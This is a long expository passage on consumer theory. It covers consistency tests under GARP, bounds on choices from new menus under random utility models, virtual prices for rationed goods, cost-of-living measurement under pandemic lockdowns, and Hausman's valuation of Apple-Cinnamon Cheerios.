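Passing the test may not be strong evidence of consistency either. Someone who picks a random point on the budget line in each of the first two weeks violates GARP only if each point falls on the third of its line that was also affordable in the other week. The chance of this is one in nine, so he passes eight times out of nine. Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, therefore judge the theory by a measure of predictive success that counts a pass for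 less when the test is easy. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, in *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?*, reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that a consumer behaves randomly. They conclude that she is approximately rational only if her purchases give sufficient evidence against that hypothesis.

Consistency in one setting may also not carry over to another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, compared people's supermarket purchases with their choices in experiments. Consistency in the supermarket was not correlated with consistency in risky experimental choices, although consistency scores on different experimental tasks were moderately correlated.

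### Goods with missing prices

So far we have assumed that the economist knows the price of everything the consumer could have bought. To see why this matters, suppose a train had run in the first two weeks at $1 a trip and the resident had never taken it. In week 3 the fare is still $1, and she divides her $8 among b bus rides, c car trips and z train trips. GARP requires

b + 2c + z ≥ 10 and 2b + c + z ≥ 10.

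Since b + c + z = 8, these reduce to c ≥ 2 and b ≥ 2, so she will take at most four train trips. She declined the train in both weeks, and the fare she declined limits how many train trips she will take at the new prices.

The economist often doesn't know that fare. Shopping records commonly include a product's price only when someone buys it. Crawford and Polisson describe a British shopper who bought 2,901 different products over 207 days. The price was missing for 98.4% of the 600,507 combinations of product and day. In each case, the shopper could have declined the product, or it could have been unavailable.

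Researchers often fill in a missing price with the price another shopper paid. This works poorly if the product was out of stock, and with thousands of products there may be no other purchase at the same place and time. Crawford and Polisson leave the missing prices unknown and ask whether any positive prices could fill the gaps so that the whole record satisfies GARP. They call these support prices. For a good the shopper bought, the support price is the recorded one. For a good she didn't buy, it is a price at which she would have chosen to buy none, whether or not the good was in stock.

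Crawford and Polisson keep the Afriat inequalities linear by treating each product of a missing price and λ_t as a single unknown. Multiplying two separate unknowns would make the inequalities hard to solve.

Purchase data can fail the test even when many prices are missing. In one of their examples, with three goods and five purchases, a third of the prices are unknown. Two of the purchases are the bundles (5, 2) and (2, 5) from above, with none of the third good. The third good's price doesn't affect the cost of either bundle, so no choice of missing prices removes the contradiction.

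In another example the purchases are consistent, and Crawford and Polisson bound how much a consumer gains from moving to a new budget of 16.2 at prices (3.75, 2, 3.4). Her old bundle, (1, 2, 2), would cost 14.55 at those prices. She could buy it again and have 1.65 left, so she gains at least that much. The upper bound is 9.05, more than five times the lower bound, because a much cheaper bundle might have been just as good for her as the old one.

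Crawford and Polisson observe that dropping a good nobody ever bought doesn't change the result of the consistency test, but may change predictions at new budgets. Suppose the train opens in week 3 at $1 a trip. It had no fare in weeks 1 and 2, so we can use any support price for those weeks. At $1,000 a trip, even a hundredth of a trip would have cost the resident her whole $10 budget in either week. Both inequalities then hold for any bundle with at least that much train travel, and a higher support price does the same for smaller amounts. So she could take no train trips in week 3 or spend all $8 on them. This is the earlier result, that any v(z) fits the records, in a setting with prices.

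One restriction still holds. If she takes no train trips in week 3, she must take between two and six bus rides, because the missing fare then doesn't affect the cost of her bundle. To put an upper limit on her train trips, we need information about the fare that would have kept her off the train, which her bus and car purchases alone don't reveal. For example, if we knew that $1.10 would have been enough in both earlier weeks, we could conclude that she takes at most five train trips in week 3.

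## Bounds on a population's choices from new menus

Varian's method needs several choices by the same consumer. More often, an observer sees each person choose once, and different people choose from different menus. Suppose half the town's residents live in districts with a bus but no safe cycle route, and 70% of them drive to work. The other half live in districts with a cycle route but no bus, and 60% of them drive. The council plans to provide both services everywhere and wants to know how many people would still drive.

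### The random utility model

In the random utility model, each person has a stable ranking of all the options, with no ties, and chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu. Rankings differ from person to person, and the observer sees only the share of people who choose each option. The choice is random only to the observer, who doesn't know the ranking of a person drawn from the population.

The model doesn't restrict how rankings vary across people. But to compare choices from different menus, we must assume that the people facing each menu have the same mix of rankings. For now, we assume the two kinds of district have the same mix.

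On the full menu, the drivers are the residents who prefer driving to both alternatives. Only 60% prefer driving to cycling, so at most 60% would drive. Since 30% prefer the bus to driving and 40% prefer cycling to driving, at most 70% prefer something to driving, and at least 30% would drive. Both extremes are possible:

| Ranking | Shares if 60% would drive | Shares if 30% would drive |
|---|---|---|
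| Driving first | 60% | 30% |
| Cycling, driving, bus | 10% | 40% |
| Bus, driving, cycling | 0% | 30% |
| Driving last | 30% | 0% |

In both columns, 70% prefer driving to the bus and 60% prefer driving to cycling. Manski (2007) developed this approach in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*. It uses observed shares to narrow down the mix of rankings, then predicts choices from a new menu.

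A third menu can narrow the range. Suppose that where cars are banned, 80% of the population take the bus and 20% cycle. At most 30% of the population prefer the bus to both cycling and driving. So at least 50% prefer driving to the bus and the bus to cycling, which makes driving their first choice. The range is now 50% to 60%.

Choices from the third menu can also contradict the model. If 95% took the bus where cars are banned, at least 65% would have to rank driving first, but only 60% prefer driving to cycling. Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, note that when people choose from every pair of three options, the shares fit the model if and only if they pass all checks of this kind.

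### Adding an option nobody has been offered

Suppose the council provides both services, and 50% of residents drive, 30% take the bus and 20% cycle. It then considers adding a train, whose share could again be anything from 0 to 100%.

Under the model, none of the existing options' shares can rise, because nobody would switch between them. Any combination of shares within this limit is possible. The train could attract only bus riders or only drivers, whereas the widely used logit model implies that it would draw from all three groups in proportion to their size.

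A trial would help even if it offered only two options. If 40% of a random group took the train when the only alternative was driving, at most 40% of residents would choose the train from the full menu.

### When people's tastes affect their menus

The two kinds of district may not have the same mix of rankings, because keen cyclists may move to places with cycle routes. If we don't assume the mix is the same, the range for the share who would drive from the full menu widens from 30–60% to 0–65%. Of the town's residents, 35% turned down an available car, so they would not drive from the full menu either. The other 65% drove, but each of them might prefer the option their district lacked.

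*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* derives bounds for such cases from the choices and the share of people who face each menu. It also proves that without the assumption, any observed choice shares are compatible with rational choice, because we can suppose that each person ranks first the option she chose.

Its main example is a food-delivery platform whose users are half sushi lovers and half pizza lovers. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant, which nobody orders from, to the listings of 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders placed by users who see the expensive one and 10% of the orders placed by users who don't. The expensive restaurant hasn't changed anyone's choice, even though it seems to make the original more attractive.

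The bounds show that this is a mistake, because adding the expensive restaurant cannot have raised the original sushi restaurant's share. Everyone saw both original restaurants and chose one of them, so exactly half of all users prefer the original sushi restaurant to the pizzeria. If everyone saw the long list, between 45% and 50% would choose the original sushi restaurant, since the 5% of users who chose it from the short list might prefer the expensive one.

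### Budgets, patches and types

When people choose quantities at given prices, a menu contains infinitely many bundles, so we can't list every ranking. *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2019) instead divides each budget line into "patches" by cutting it wherever another budget line crosses it. Each patch lies entirely on one side of each other budget line, so all the bundles in it have the same implications for consistency.

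Christensen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two observed budgets and one new one, each with three patches. To add numbers to their example, we suppose that a different random group of residents faced each observed budget. We describe each patch by the number of car trips, and residents spend the rest of their money on bus rides.

| Budget | Car trip | Bus ride | Total | Patches and observed shares |
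|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $1 | $12 | under 2 (50%), 2 to 3 (30%), over 3 (20%) |
| 2 | $1 | $1 | $8 | under 2 (20%), 2 to 6 (50%), over 6 (30%) |
| New | $1 | $3 | $12 | under 3, 3 to 6, over 6 (shares unknown) |

The next step is to list the types, meaning the combinations of patches that one person could choose. There are nine combinations for the two observed budgets, but two violate GARP. For example, a resident who took four car trips on budget 1, and one car trip and seven bus rides on budget 2, would be inconsistent, because each time the other bundle was cheaper. Seven rational types remain, and GARP also limits what each can choose on the new budget:

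| Car trips on budget 1 | Car trips on budget 2 | Car trips allowed on the new budget |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | Under 2 | Any |
| Under 2 | 2 to 6 | Any |
| Under 2 | Over 6 | Over 6 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 6 | Any |
| 2 to 3 | Over 6 | Over 6 |
| Over 3 | 2 to 6 | Over 3 |
| Over 3 | Over 6 | Over 6 |

We don't know what share of residents belongs to each type, but the types' shares must add up to the observed shares. For example, the first three must total 50%. We look for the mixtures that meet these conditions and make a share on the new budget as high or as low as possible. The conditions and the share we want are both sums of the unknown type shares, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

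Between zero and 70% of residents would take fewer than three car trips on the new budget. The 20% who take over three on budget 1 cannot be among them, nor can the 30% who take over six on budget 2. If the first group falls entirely within the second, only 30% of residents are ruled out, which gives the upper bound of 70%. The share who would take over six car trips on the new budget is between 30% and 100%.

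The shares don't restrict where people choose within a patch, so bounds on an average use the lowest and highest values in each patch. Here the average number of car trips lies between 1.8 (70% taking none and 30% taking six) and 12. Kitamura and Stoye prove that such bounds cannot be tightened without more information.

Recording the same people's choices on both budgets can narrow the bounds. If nobody belonged to both the 20% and the 30%, half the residents could not be among those taking fewer than three car trips, so that group's maximum share would fall from 70% to 50%.

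### If preferences change or form cycles

Records that follow the same people over time also show that some choose inconsistently. Kashaev and colleagues therefore let each person's utility function change in any way from one period to the next. In an experiment they analyze, 2,135 people made a series of choices between pairs of lotteries. About 8% made choices that were inconsistent with a fixed utility function, but the data did not reject the model with changing preferences.

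The added flexibility can weaken predictions considerably. If the town's 70% came from January and its 60% from February, and tastes could have changed in between, the January figure would not restrict choices in February. The share who would choose driving from the full menu in February could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, instead of 30% to 60%. A single person's history would not restrict her next choice at all. Kashaev and colleagues recover some precision by following many people who face different sequences of menus, which gives tighter bounds than treating each period's choices as a separate sample.

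Another approach drops transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers driving to the bus and the bus to cycling also prefers driving to cycling. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* finds that British household spending contradicts random utility but is compatible with a model that allows nontransitive preferences.

In the town, dropping transitivity removes the benefit of the third menu. We used transitivity to infer that at least 50% of residents rank driving first. Without it, 20% could prefer driving to the bus, the bus to cycling and cycling to driving, so the lower bound returns to 30%. The loss is often smaller with real spending data, where chains of comparisons have added little to the bounds.

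### Buying or not buying

The patch method becomes impractical when people face many different prices and incomes, because the number of types grows quickly. *The Empirical Content of Binary Choice Models* (Bhattacharya, 2020) gives a much simpler method for decisions with two options, such as whether to buy a weekly transit pass.

A person with income y who faces price p chooses between the pass with y − p dollars and no pass with y dollars. If everyone prefers more money to less, the share who buy cannot fall when y − p rises and y stays fixed, and cannot rise when y rises and y − p stays fixed. Bhattacharya proves that, apart from technical conditions, these are the only restrictions that rational choice places on the shares.

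Suppose we want to predict how many people with $500 a week would buy a pass for $25. They would have $475 left if they bought it and $500 if they didn't. We have two observations, and assume that tastes don't vary with income:

- 25% of people with $510 buy at $35. They also have $475 left if they buy, but $510 if they don't. Not buying is less attractive at the new budget, so at least 25% will buy.
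- 40% of people with $495 buy at $15. They have $480 left if they buy and $495 if they don't. Buying is less attractive at the new budget and not buying is more attractive, so at most 40% will buy.

Every share from 25% to 40% is possible. If no observed budget allows such a comparison, the bounds are 0% and 100%. *Income Effects and Rationalizability in Multinomial Choice Models* (Bhattacharya, 2020) derives conditions for larger menus that also give simple bounds.

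### The value of adding or removing an option

Choice shares can also show how much people would lose if an option disappeared. Suppose the bus fare is normally $2, but the council charges different random groups of residents different fares, and 40% ride at $2, 25% at $3 and 10% at $4. A resident would lose more than $1 if the bus service closed exactly when she would still ride at a fare more than $1 higher. So about 25% would lose more than $1 a day and 10% more than $2.

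Bhattacharya (2018), in *Empirical welfare analysis for discrete choice*, shows that this reasoning holds however tastes vary, if other prices stay the same. The average loss is the area under the demand curve above the current fare:

average loss = ∫ q(r, y) dr, from r = p upward,

where q(r, y) is the share of people with income y who would ride at fare r. In the town, at least 25% would ride at any fare between $2 and $3, and at least 10% at any fare between $3 and $4. The average loss is therefore at least $0.25 + $0.10 = $0.35 per resident.

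We can't put a useful upper bound on the average loss without knowing the fare at which demand reaches zero, since a few residents might pay very high fares. If we knew that nobody would pay $5, the average loss would be at most $0.40 + $0.25 + $0.10 = $0.75. Bhattacharya points out that data on demand at such fares are rare because sellers have no reason to charge a price at which nobody buys.

This formula measures what residents would give up to keep the bus. The compensation they would need after losing it can be larger or smaller, because compensation raises their income. To calculate the average compensation, we replace q(r, y) with q(r, y + r − p), the share who would ride if their income rose by as much as the fare did.

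Bhattacharya applied his methods to data on how people choose to fish, and estimated the loss from removing one of the options. His methods and a conventional formula that assumes a particular form of utility gave opposite answers about whether losses rise or fall with income.

Improvements in quality are harder to value. Even if the council knew how many residents would pay each fare for hourly buses and for buses every five minutes, it would not know the distribution of the improvement's value across residents. Those numbers don't show whether the residents who would pay most for one service would also pay most for the other.

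The formulas for removing an option also give the value of adding one, with the two measures swapped, but they require data on choices made after the option becomes available. Before the train opens, q is unknown at every fare. Residents can ignore a train they don't want, so on average they cannot lose from it if other prices stay the same. Their gain could be anything from zero to their entire income.

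## Rationed consumers and the price they would have paid

Some goods are sold only in a quantity that someone else has set. If a wartime government limits each person to 20 units of sugar a month and a shopper buys all 20, an observer can't tell whether she wanted 21 units or 200. Her purchases reflect the size of the ration, so they don't show how much she values sugar.

A ration here means a fixed quantity that the consumer must accept whatever the price. It can be zero, as when a government closes every restaurant. It can also be more than she wants. Deaton and Muellbauer treat unemployment this way in *Functional Forms for Labor Supply and Commodity Demands* (1981), because someone who can't find work has more free time than she would choose at the going wage.

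### The virtual price

In 1941, with Britain at war, the economist Erwin Rothbarth proposed describing rationed consumers by the prices at which they would have freely chosen their rations. He called these virtual prices, as Diewert and Feenstra (2022) recount in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products*.

Suppose a shopper has $100 a month, and sugar and other goods both cost $1 a unit. If she has z units of sugar and x units of other goods, her utility is

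u(x, z) = ½ ln x + ½ ln z.

With equal weights on the two logarithms, she always spends half her money on each good if she can choose freely, so she buys 50 units of each. A ration of 20 units of sugar leaves her $80, which she spends on other goods. She would choose this bundle freely only if the 20 units of sugar also cost $80, so the virtual price is $4 per unit. She would need an income of $160 to afford the bundle at that price.

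The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the prices of other goods, w the actual price of sugar and ŵ its virtual price. Let e(u, p, w) be the least money she needs to reach utility u when she can buy freely. At the virtual price she would choose z units of sugar, so she would spend ŵz on sugar and the rest, e(u, p, ŵ) − ŵz, on other goods. Under rationing she has the same z units of sugar, so she needs the same other goods to reach the same utility. But she pays only w for each unit of sugar. Her constrained expenditure, the least money she needs to reach u with the ration in place, is therefore

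e*(u, p, w, z) = e(u, p, ŵ) + (w − ŵ)z.

In the example this is 160 + (1 − 4) × 20 = 100, which is her actual income.

The formula also gives the value of a slightly larger ration. The virtual price falls as z rises, but this has no effect on e* to a first approximation. A fall of one cent in ŵ lowers e(u, p, ŵ) by z cents, because she would be buying z units, and it raises −ŵz by the same amount. Only the direct effect of z remains:

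∂e*/∂z = w − ŵ.

One more unit of ration therefore reduces the money she needs by about ŵ − w, or $3 in the example. The exact saving is $2.81, because the virtual price falls a little as the ration increases. For an unemployed person, the virtual price of free time is below the wage she could earn, so having to take an extra hour of it makes her worse off.

She would pay only $20 to end rationing, because with $80 and no ration she would buy 40 units of each good and be exactly as well off as she is now. If she could still buy freely, she would need $45 in compensation to accept the ration. Multiplying the $3 by the 30 units of sugar she has lost gives $90, which overstates her loss by either measure. Schreyer (2026), in *What's in A Price?*, distinguishes virtual prices from this kind of compensation. Virtual prices are comparable with market prices because both measure the value of one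 more unit, whereas the compensation for losing a large quantity measures the whole effect on welfare.

Around 1950, James Tobin and Hendrik Houthakker worked out how rationing changes people's demand for other goods. Deaton and Muellbauer note that this method describes demand only near the point where the ration begins to bind, which is 50 units in the example. Neary and Roberts (1980), in *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*, used virtual prices to extend the results to rations of any size.

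The extension requires convex preferences, meaning that the consumer likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Otherwise a virtual price may not exist. For example, someone who wants either a full course of piano lessons or none may not freely choose half a course at any price. Podkaminer went further in *A Generalized Theory of Household Behavior Under Rationing*, concluding that Neary and Roberts's method works only in very restricted circumstances.

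### Shrinking the ration to zero

As the government cuts the sugar ration, the shopper's virtual price rises. With the utility function above, it is (100 − z)/z, which has no upper limit. If her utility is instead ½ ln x + ½ ln(z + 10), as if she always had ten units of sugar from another source, her virtual price is (100 − z)/(z + 10), which never exceeds $10.

| Sugar ration | Virtual price with ln z | Virtual price with ln(z + 10) |
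|---|---|---|
| 20 | $4.00 | $2.67 |
| 10 | $9.00 | $4.50 |
| 1 | $99.00 | $9.00 |
| 0 | No finite price | $10.00 |

The loss from rationing can be finite even when the virtual price is infinite. With ln z, no amount of money could compensate the shopper for having no sugar. But if her utility were √x + √z, an extra $100 would fully compensate her, even though the virtual price would still rise without limit as the ration approached zero. She would need 200 units of other goods to match the 50 units of sugar and 50 of other goods that she would have chosen freely. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between goods as relative prices change, is two in this example. Diewert and Feenstra show that, for this family of utility functions, the loss is finite when that elasticity is greater than one.

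### Spillovers onto other goods

A ration also changes purchases of unrationed goods. Howard (1977), in *Rationing, Quantity Constraints, and Consumption Theory*, therefore wrote demand as a function of quantities as well as prices. The virtual price gives the size of this change, because a rationed consumer buys the same other goods as an unrationed consumer who faces the virtual price and has the matching income. The shopper's matching income is $160, and half of it, $80, goes to other goods, compared with $50 before rationing.

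Some economists have assumed that the spillover onto each good is proportional to the gap between the ration and what the consumer would have chosen. Deaton and Muellbauer show that this is a fair approximation whenever the gap is small. The proportionality holds for gaps of every size only if demand for the other goods is linear in both the ration and the money left after paying for it.

Spillovers can also depend on how goods are used together. An unemployed person has less money and more time, and the extra time might lead her to buy more ingredients and fewer ready meals. If her preferences among goods don't depend on her free time, unemployment affects her purchases only through her income.

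Even complete data on spillovers, the changes in what people buy when the supply of a rationed good changes, do not identify the value of the rationed good. If people buy more bus rides when the council runs more buses, they seem to value the extra buses, but the increase in rides does not identify how much.

### Why the value is still not identified

Suppose u(x, z) explains everything a consumer buys under rationing. Take any function F that increases in its first argument, and form

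U(x, z) = F(u(x, z), z).

The consumer chooses x but has to accept the ration z. Suppose her utility is either u(x, z) or U(x, z) = F(u(x, z), z), where F is increasing in u. For any given z, both functions rank the bundles x in the same order, so they predict the same purchases at every ration, price and income. But F can also depend directly on z, so we can choose an F that makes a larger ration as desirable or undesirable as we like.

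We can see this in the virtual price. Write F_u and F_z for the derivatives of F with respect to its two arguments, and u_x for the derivative of u with respect to x. If other goods cost $1 a unit, the virtual price under the new function is

ŵ + F_z / (F_u u_x).

F_z can be any number, so the virtual price can be too. In the sugar example u_x is 1/160, and subtracting 3z/160 from utility lowers the virtual price from $4 to $1. With this new utility, the shopper still spends $80 on other goods, but she would have chosen 20 units of sugar even without rationing.

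The train in the first section was the special case in which z was always zero. Here z varies and purchases respond to it, but the value remains unidentified. Bullock and Minot (2006), in *On Measuring the Value of a Nonmarket Good Using Market Data*, use a utility function that we can apply to buses:

u = z ln(r + 1) + ln x,

where r is a resident's bus rides, x is her other spending and z is the number of buses an hour, which the council decides. With $10 to spend and a fare of $1, she takes 8.17 rides if there are five buses an hour and 8.43 if there are six. According to this function, the sixth bus is worth $3.00 to her, because she would be equally well off with six buses and $7.00 as with five buses and $10.

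But suppose she also dislikes the noise of buses passing her house, so we subtract z from her utility. She still takes 8.17 rides with five buses and 8.43 with six, but the sixth bus is now worth only $1.77. If we subtract 3z instead, the sixth bus makes her worse off, even though she still rides more often when it runs.

*Preference-Theoretic Weak Complementarity* (Brown, 2008) describes the missing information in terms of indifference curves. A resident's purchases show one complete set of curves when she has five buses and another when she has six. They don't show which curve in the second set is as good for her as a given curve in the first. Any matching of curves across the two sets that preserves their order fits the data.

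It also doesn't help if purchases pass a consistency test. Lahiri (1993) proved in *Revealed Preference Under Rationing* that if demand under rationing satisfies a version of the strong axiom, a close relative of GARP, then some utility function represents it. But the theorem doesn't imply that this utility function is unique.

An actual wartime ration is usually a maximum, so a shopper's choice reveals a little more. If she could have bought less sugar but took her full allowance, the last unit was worth at least its price to her. If sugar sells for $1 a unit, her virtual price is at least $1, but it could be $1.01 or $100.

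### Periods without the ration

One way to identify the value is to observe the consumer when she can choose the quantity freely. Suppose the shopper's record includes two months before rationing began.

| Month | Price of sugar | Income | Other goods bought | Sugar bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $120 | 60 | 30 |
| B | $8 | $240 | 120 | 15 |

Her later rationed bundle, 80 units of other goods and 20 of sugar, would have cost exactly her income in each month, so the bundles she bought were at least as good for her. By GARP, neither of them can then be cheaper than the rationed bundle at the virtual price:

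- Month A: 60 + 30ŵ ≥ 80 + 20ŵ, so ŵ ≥ 2.
- Month B: 120 + 15ŵ ≥ 80 + 20ŵ, so ŵ ≤ 8.

Consistency alone thus puts the virtual price between $2 and $8. The upper limit comes from month B, when sugar was so expensive that she bought less than her later ration. If sugar had always been cheap before the war, we would have only a lower limit.

To get a single number, economists usually assume a particular form for the utility function. Deaton and Muellbauer derive pairs of demand functions, one for free consumers and one for rationed consumers, from the same preferences. A researcher can then estimate both together, using households that can choose their working hours and households that can't. Barten and Bettendorf (1995), in *Rationnement dans les systèmes de demande*, propose a way to calculate virtual prices from existing estimates of demand functions.

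All of these methods assume that tastes are the same with and without the ration. This may be false if war changes what people want to eat, or if people who lose their jobs already had different tastes from those who keep them.

### Assumptions about how goods interact

Often consumers have never had a period of free choice. For example, no resident has ever bought buses per hour at a market price, so economists have to assume something about how bus frequency interacts with a good that residents do buy.

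The most common assumption is weak complementarity, which the economist Karl-Göran Mäler developed in the early 1970s using the example of a fishery. Under this assumption, someone who doesn't fish doesn't care about the quality of the fishery. In the town, a resident who takes no bus rides doesn't care how often the buses run. The original utility function satisfies this assumption because z ln(r + 1) is zero when r is zero, but the versions with noise don't.

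Weak complementarity lets us match the two sets of indifference curves. If we raise the fare until the resident stops riding, while compensating her to keep her utility constant, the total compensation is the value to her of being able to ride at the original fare. We can calculate this amount for five buses and again for six. Since she doesn't care about frequency once she has stopped riding, the second amount minus the first is the value of the sixth bus. Bullock and Minot show how to compute this value from any well-defined demand functions, and their method recovers the $3.00 in the example.

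Brown separates the two conditions this requires. There must be some fare at which the resident would stop riding, which demand data can show. She must also be indifferent to bus frequency when she doesn't ride, which purchases can sometimes refute but never confirm. If frequency doesn't matter to non-riders, it can't affect how they divide their money among other goods. Evidence that the same non-riders bought more earplugs when buses became more frequent would therefore count against the assumption. But even if their purchases didn't change, they could still dislike the noise.

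Herriges, Kling and Phaneuf (2004) use a model of recreation demand in *What's the use?* to show that estimates of value can vary significantly with the assumed preferences. Bullock and Minot also consider an alternative called weak neutrality, which relies on a good whose purchases wouldn't respond to z if the consumer's utility stayed constant. Any response therefore shows that she has become better or worse off. In a bass-fishing example, they calculate that a change is worth −$7.69 through its effect on fishing and $10.11 apart from fishing, or $2.42 in total. Under weak complementarity, the second amount would have been zero by assumption.

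Ebert (1998), in *Evaluation of Nonmarket Goods*, prefers to add data on what people are willing to pay for small changes in z, which he considers less arbitrary than the usual assumptions. Experiments that offer people money to give up free digital services provide related data. Schreyer notes that these experiments measure average compensation for the quantity lost, so further assumptions are needed to infer a virtual price.

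### When lockdowns removed goods from sale

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments in effect set a ration of zero for restaurant meals, foreign travel and many other services. Statistical offices still had to publish a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a typical basket of purchases, even though much of the basket was no longer on sale. The International Monetary Fund and other agencies advised them to estimate each missing price by adjusting the last observed price for inflation in similar goods.

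Diewert and Fox (2020), in *Measuring Real Consumption and CPI Bias under Lockdown Conditions*, argued that a cost-of-living measure should value a missing good at its reservation price, which is the virtual price at a quantity of zero. The adjusted old price is correct only if the goods still on sale are perfect substitutes for the missing ones, and is otherwise too low.

They illustrated how large the error could be with a hypothetical economy in which a lockdown removes goods that had made up half of consumer spending, while all other prices stay the same. They assumed an elasticity of demand of ½, so a 1% price increase would reduce purchases of the missing goods by 0.5%. If demand falls along a straight line, it reaches zero when the price has risen by 200%, to three times its old level.

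At these prices the old basket costs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 times as much as before. The new basket contains none of the missing goods, so its cost hasn't changed. Diewert and Fox average the two ratios by taking the square root of their product, which gives a rise in the cost of living of about 41%. An index that carries the old prices forward shows no inflation, so it is about 30% too low and overstates real consumption by about 40%. If households buy the same amounts of the remaining goods as before, real consumption falls to 50% of its old level by the official method, but to about 35% by the better estimate.

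These numbers depend heavily on the elasticity. Repeating the calculation with other values gives:

| Elasticity of demand | Reservation price, as a multiple of the old price | Rise in the cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 5 | 73% |
| ½ | 3 | 41% |
| 1 | 2 | 22% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 12% |

The numbers also depend on demand falling in a straight line to zero. Earlier sales cannot confirm this because few restaurants have charged three times the normal price.

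In *Measuring Inflation under Pandemic Conditions* (2021), Diewert and Fox accept that statistical offices probably can't estimate reservation prices in time for publication. They recommend surveying household spending continuously, so that the index at least reflects what people are buying. One discussant, quoted in their rejoinder, objected that most official indexes track the cost of a basket, an approach that in principle excludes prices nobody can observe. The objection is reasonable if the index is meant to record market prices, but such an index can't show how much worse off people are when goods disappear.

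The pandemic also changed what people wanted. Someone who is afraid of catching the virus in a restaurant loses little when it closes, even if she ate there every week before. Diewert and Fox therefore suggest separate cost-of-living indexes for preferences before and during the pandemic. Sales from before the lockdown help estimate only the pre-pandemic index. A new good has no earlier sales, so economists have to estimate its virtual price before launch from what people buy after launch.

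## Measuring the value of a new good after its launch

Once a product is on the market, economists can use its sales to estimate how much people gained from its arrival. The British economist John Hicks proposed the basic method in 1940. He treated a good that doesn't exist yet as if it were priced just high enough that nobody buys it. This price is the virtual price of a good with a ration of zero. Launching the good then has the same effect on consumers as cutting its price from the virtual price to the actual one, so economists can value the launch as they would any other price cut.

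Hicks wanted to compare a country's real income in two years when different goods were on sale. Calculating official inflation figures raises the same problem. Jerry Hausman (2003) complains in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* that the US index left out cellular phones for their first 15 years, and even then did not account for what buyers had gained from them. He estimates that gain at more than $50 billion in 1994.

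### From sales to a value

Suppose the town has built its railway, and the council charges different fares in otherwise similar weeks. Residents take 1,000 train trips a day when the fare is $4 and 500 when it is $5. Hicks's method has three steps.

1. Estimate the demand curve. If it is a straight line, each extra dollar on the fare reduces demand by 500 trips.
2. Extend the curve until demand is zero. This happens at a fare of $6, the virtual price.
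3. Calculate how much money would replace the train. This is roughly the area between the demand curve and the current fare. At $4, it is ½ × (6 − 4) × 1,000 = $1,000 a day.

In a passage that Diewert and Feenstra quote, Hicks defined the virtual price of a good as the price at which nobody in the community buys it. For a new train service, that price therefore depends on the rider willing to pay the most, and most residents would stop taking the train at a lower fare.

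The area in step 3 is approximate because a higher fare makes riders poorer, which also affects how often they travel. Hausman removes this effect with the same imagined compensation as in the earlier calculation for bus frequency. In the notation of the previous section, the money that would replace the train is

e(u, p, w*) − e(u, p, w),

where u is residents' utility with the train running, p stands for other prices, w is the actual fare, and w* is the fare at which people with that utility would stop riding. An economist who has estimated the demand curve can derive the function e from it without further assumptions. The correction is small for a product that takes up little of people's budgets, such as a brand of breakfast cereal.

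Like the methods for rationed goods, this method assumes that tastes do not change. If publicity for the opening made residents like train travel, the method would measure the train's value using their new tastes.

### The value of a breakfast cereal

General Mills launched Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios in 1989, when it already sold Cheerios, its largest brand, and Honey-Nut Cheerios. Hausman (1996), in *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition*, chose Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios because a skeptic might expect a third flavor to be worth almost nothing to shoppers.

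His main data were supermarket scanner records from seven American metropolitan areas, covering 137 weeks from January 1990 to August 1992. Shoppers could choose from more than a hundred brands, far too many to estimate how the price of each one affected the sales of every other. Hausman therefore split demand into three levels:

- how much cereal people buy in total
- how they divide it among adult, child and family cereals
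- how they divide their spending on family cereals among nine brands, including the three kinds of Cheerios

At the lowest level, he let any brand be a close or a distant substitute for any other. Leaving out terms for the city, the date and store displays, his equation for each brand's share of spending was

s_i = a_i + b_i ln(Y/P) + Σ_j g_ij ln p_j,

where Y is spending on family cereals, P is a price index for them, and p_j is the price of brand j. The coefficient g_ij shows how brand j's price affects brand i's share.

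The results implied that a 1% increase in the price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios would reduce its sales by about 2.2%. The average price was $3.48 a pound, and estimated demand fell to zero at $7.14, with a standard error of $1.33. The gain to consumers was about $78 million a year across the United States, or 31 cents per person.

No store in the data had charged as much as $7.14, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve at unobserved prices. Hausman therefore also calculated a more cautious figure by replacing the curve with its tangent at $3.48, the straight line with the same slope as the curve at that point. Demand on this line falls to zero at a price between about $5.55 and $5.94.

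This is a lower bound on the virtual price if the curve is convex, meaning that demand falls more slowly as the price rises. Convexity is usually plausible, but it can fail when a product has a near-perfect substitute. Suppose the town's residents would be just as happy to take a coach that costs $5.10. Demand for the train would then collapse once the fare passed $5.10, and the train would be worth about $800 a day instead of the $1,000 that the straight line implies. Hausman considers such cases unlikely for most new products because brand names make them imperfect substitutes for existing ones.

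He also extrapolated from this one brand to cereal as a whole. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. If each had a virtual price of about twice its actual price, an index that ignored new brands would overstate cereal prices by about 25%. This estimate is much less secure than the one for Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios. Of the roughly 190 brands launched since 1980, more than 95 had disappeared and only two had a market share above 1%. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, with 1.6% of sales, was an exceptional success, so its virtual price may not be typical.

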